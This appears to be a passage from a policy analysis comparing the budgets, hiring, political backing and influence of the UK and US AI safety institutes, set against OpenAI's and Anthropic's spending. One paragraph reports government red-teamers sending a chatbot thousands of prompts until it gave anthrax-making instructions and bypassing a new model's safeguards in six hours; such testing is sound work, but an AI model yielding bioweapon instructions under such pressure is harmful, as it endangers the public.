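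These are good terms for an office of a few dozen people. American developers have strong reasons to cooperate with their own government whatever its testing budget, because it buys their products and can restrict their exports. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

Britain has much less power over these companies, so the quality of its team probably matters more to its access. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 without releasing it to the public, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The New York Times. The institute published findings six days later. Beaumont attributed developers' continuing cooperation to the rigour of the tests. As director, he has an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, money helped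 Britain gain access indirectly, by paying for a team that the companies found useful.

The UK institute's access is also limited. The New York Times noted that its researchers do not learn how the companies train their leading models. The White House request that cut them off from new models for 17 days in the autumn of 2026 was unrelated to the institute's budget.

The difference in money shows more clearly in what the testers found. According to Transformer's comparison, the safety documents that developers published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US institute. A larger team can keep specialists attacking one model while others test the next. Four of the British testers whom The New York Times watched used a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions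 for making anthrax. The team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest model in about six hours.

The developers' documents are incomplete evidence, because companies choose what to publish and the US institute may have reported its most sensitive findings in secret. The institute also found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 with a small team. The documents are nevertheless consistent with the 2024 joint tests, in which the US team covered much the same subjects as the UK team but less thoroughly.

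### Pay, hiring rules and an outside chair

The two institutes' official pay limits are almost identical, at about $194,000 in Britain and $195,200 in the United States, though IFP says NIST could pay senior researchers more through special federal appointments. Both institutes recruit people who would have to give up far larger salaries. The New York Times reported that many of the British institute's staff had given up pay packages worth millions of dollars.

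The UK institute's freedom over hiring was more valuable than its freedom over pay. Between February 2024 and March 2026 its technical staff grew from 23 to more than 100, while its yearly budget stayed near £65 million. The money made those hires possible, but it was available before most of them were made. The institute's ability to recruit had improved, helped by its exemptions from the usual hiring rules.

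Britain's first months are an even better test of whether money alone attracts senior researchers. The Taskforce had its £100 million two months before Ian Hogarth became chair, but it attracted them only after he was appointed. Hogarth's contacts probably explain some of the change, but Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had also planned a summit for November, which gave recruits a deadline and an audience.

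Hogarth's industry background brought credibility but also conflicts of interest. He was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after becoming chair. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, according to The New York Times, might soon be worth $900 billion. Few governments can expect their next chair to give up an investment that could grow that much.

The US institute had no outside chair like Ian Hogarth, but it had Paul Christiano, whose standing among researchers was at least as high. He was still its head of AI safety in 2026, and Transformer reported that the team's technical talent is widely considered some of the strongest in Washington. The lack of such a chair may have slowed American recruitment in 2024, but it explains little of what happened to the institute later.

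### Political backing

The US institute's budget was about $15 million in both fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, so the budget does not explain why it published detailed tests in the first year and stopped in the second. According to Transformer, in June 2026 the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments. NIST's page for the institute includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, so the halt either came later that month or did not cover foreign models at first.

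The US institute also lost a director for political reasons. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, agreed to lead it in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days into the job. Transformer reported that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. Burns had accepted the job even though low pay is the usual explanation for why the federal government struggles to recruit experts, and the one Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, gave Congress.

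The government's response to Mythos and Fable shows how little influence good testing can have. The US institute seems to have tested the model involved days before the government blocked access to it, and the institute's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer described the decisions as the result of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the tests had little effect. A budget five times as large would have produced better evidence, but the decision-makers still would not have been obliged to read it.

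White House involvement in running the institute also began earlier than the first reports in the autumn suggested. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, said that Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage the institute jointly with him about six months before October. That would be around April, two months before publication stopped. The administration then planned to move three senior institute officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The timing makes White House influence a more likely explanation for the end of the institute's reports, but it does not prove that Kratsios or Cairncross ended them.

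In Britain, Jade Leung advised the prime minister on AI while serving as the institute's chief technology officer, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. It has no more legal power than its American counterpart, but its findings regularly reach people who can act on them. These links cost almost nothing and probably explain much of the difference in influence between the two institutes.

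Political backing and money are hard to separate completely, because governments fund what they care about. Sunak's interest in AI safety gave the UK institute both its budget and its direct access to Downing Street. But backing and money do not always rise and fall together. In its 2027 budget request, the Trump administration sought nearly three times the US institute's existing appropriation, a few months before it stopped the reports. Britain cut its institute's planned budget by 9 percent in 2025 without any obvious loss of standing.

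Congress, too, has been more willing to praise the US institute than to fund it. IFP argues that NIST could help by shifting money within its main research account, which IFP says holds about $1.1 billion, roughly 70 percent of it flexible. But Congress has capped the institute's funding at $10 million. Above that, NIST would have to pay for related work in its other AI programmes or persuade Congress to raise the cap.

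### How much borrowed experts are worth

The TRAINS taskforce gives the US institute access to specialists from other agencies without paying them. If ten agencies each lent one full-time expert, valued at IFP's figure of $350,000 a year, the help would be worth $3.5 million a year, about a third of the appropriation. If each expert gave only half a day a week, it would be worth $350,000 a year. NIST has said that people from across government may take part in evaluations and regularly provide feedback, which could describe either level of involvement.

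Even the higher figure would only raise the American total from $15 million to $18.5 million, and the British budget would still be more than four times as large. The dollar value understates the help in secret fields such as nuclear weapons, where no salary would buy a substitute. But the UK institute also gets outside help, from intelligence agency staff and national security partners.

### Beside the companies' budgets

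Both institutes are tiny compared with the companies they test. Zitron (2026), who saw OpenAI's audited accounts, reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the company spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that the Financial Times reported about the same 2025 total. OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 averaged $52.5 million a day. At that rate, the UK institute's £66 million for 2025–26 would have covered about 40 hours, and the US institute's $15 million about seven.

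More than half of OpenAI's 2025 total went to Microsoft, which received $10.59 billion, probably for the computing power to train models. OpenAI spent the remaining $8.6 billion elsewhere, and that alone was nearly 100 times the British budget.

Anthropic's published costs are more recent than OpenAI's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) took its figure for the first half of 2026 from the company's application to sell shares to the public. Sacra, an investment research site, put the total for the first nine months at $18.8 billion, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. That total includes the cost of serving customers, so it is not directly comparable with OpenAI's research figure. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $107 million a day on compute and infrastructure, more than the UK institute's planned budget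 for the whole year.

A comparison with the companies' safety spending would be fairer, but OpenAI's reported expenses do not separate safety from other research. If OpenAI had spent 1 percent of its 2025 research and development budget on safety, that would have been $192 million, more than double the UK institute's budget. The $7.5 million that OpenAI gave to the British-led Alignment Project in 2026 equaled about three and a half hours of its 2025 research and development spending, and three-quarters of what Congress allows the US institute in a year.

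Governments don't need to match these sums, because testing a model costs far less than training one. The imbalance matters more for hiring, because a company can offer one researcher several million dollars a year, and the US institute's appropriation would cover only a few such offers. It also affects the workload, because OpenAI's research spending grew about two and a half times in 2025 and Anthropic's computing costs more than quadrupled in a year, while the US appropriation did not change.
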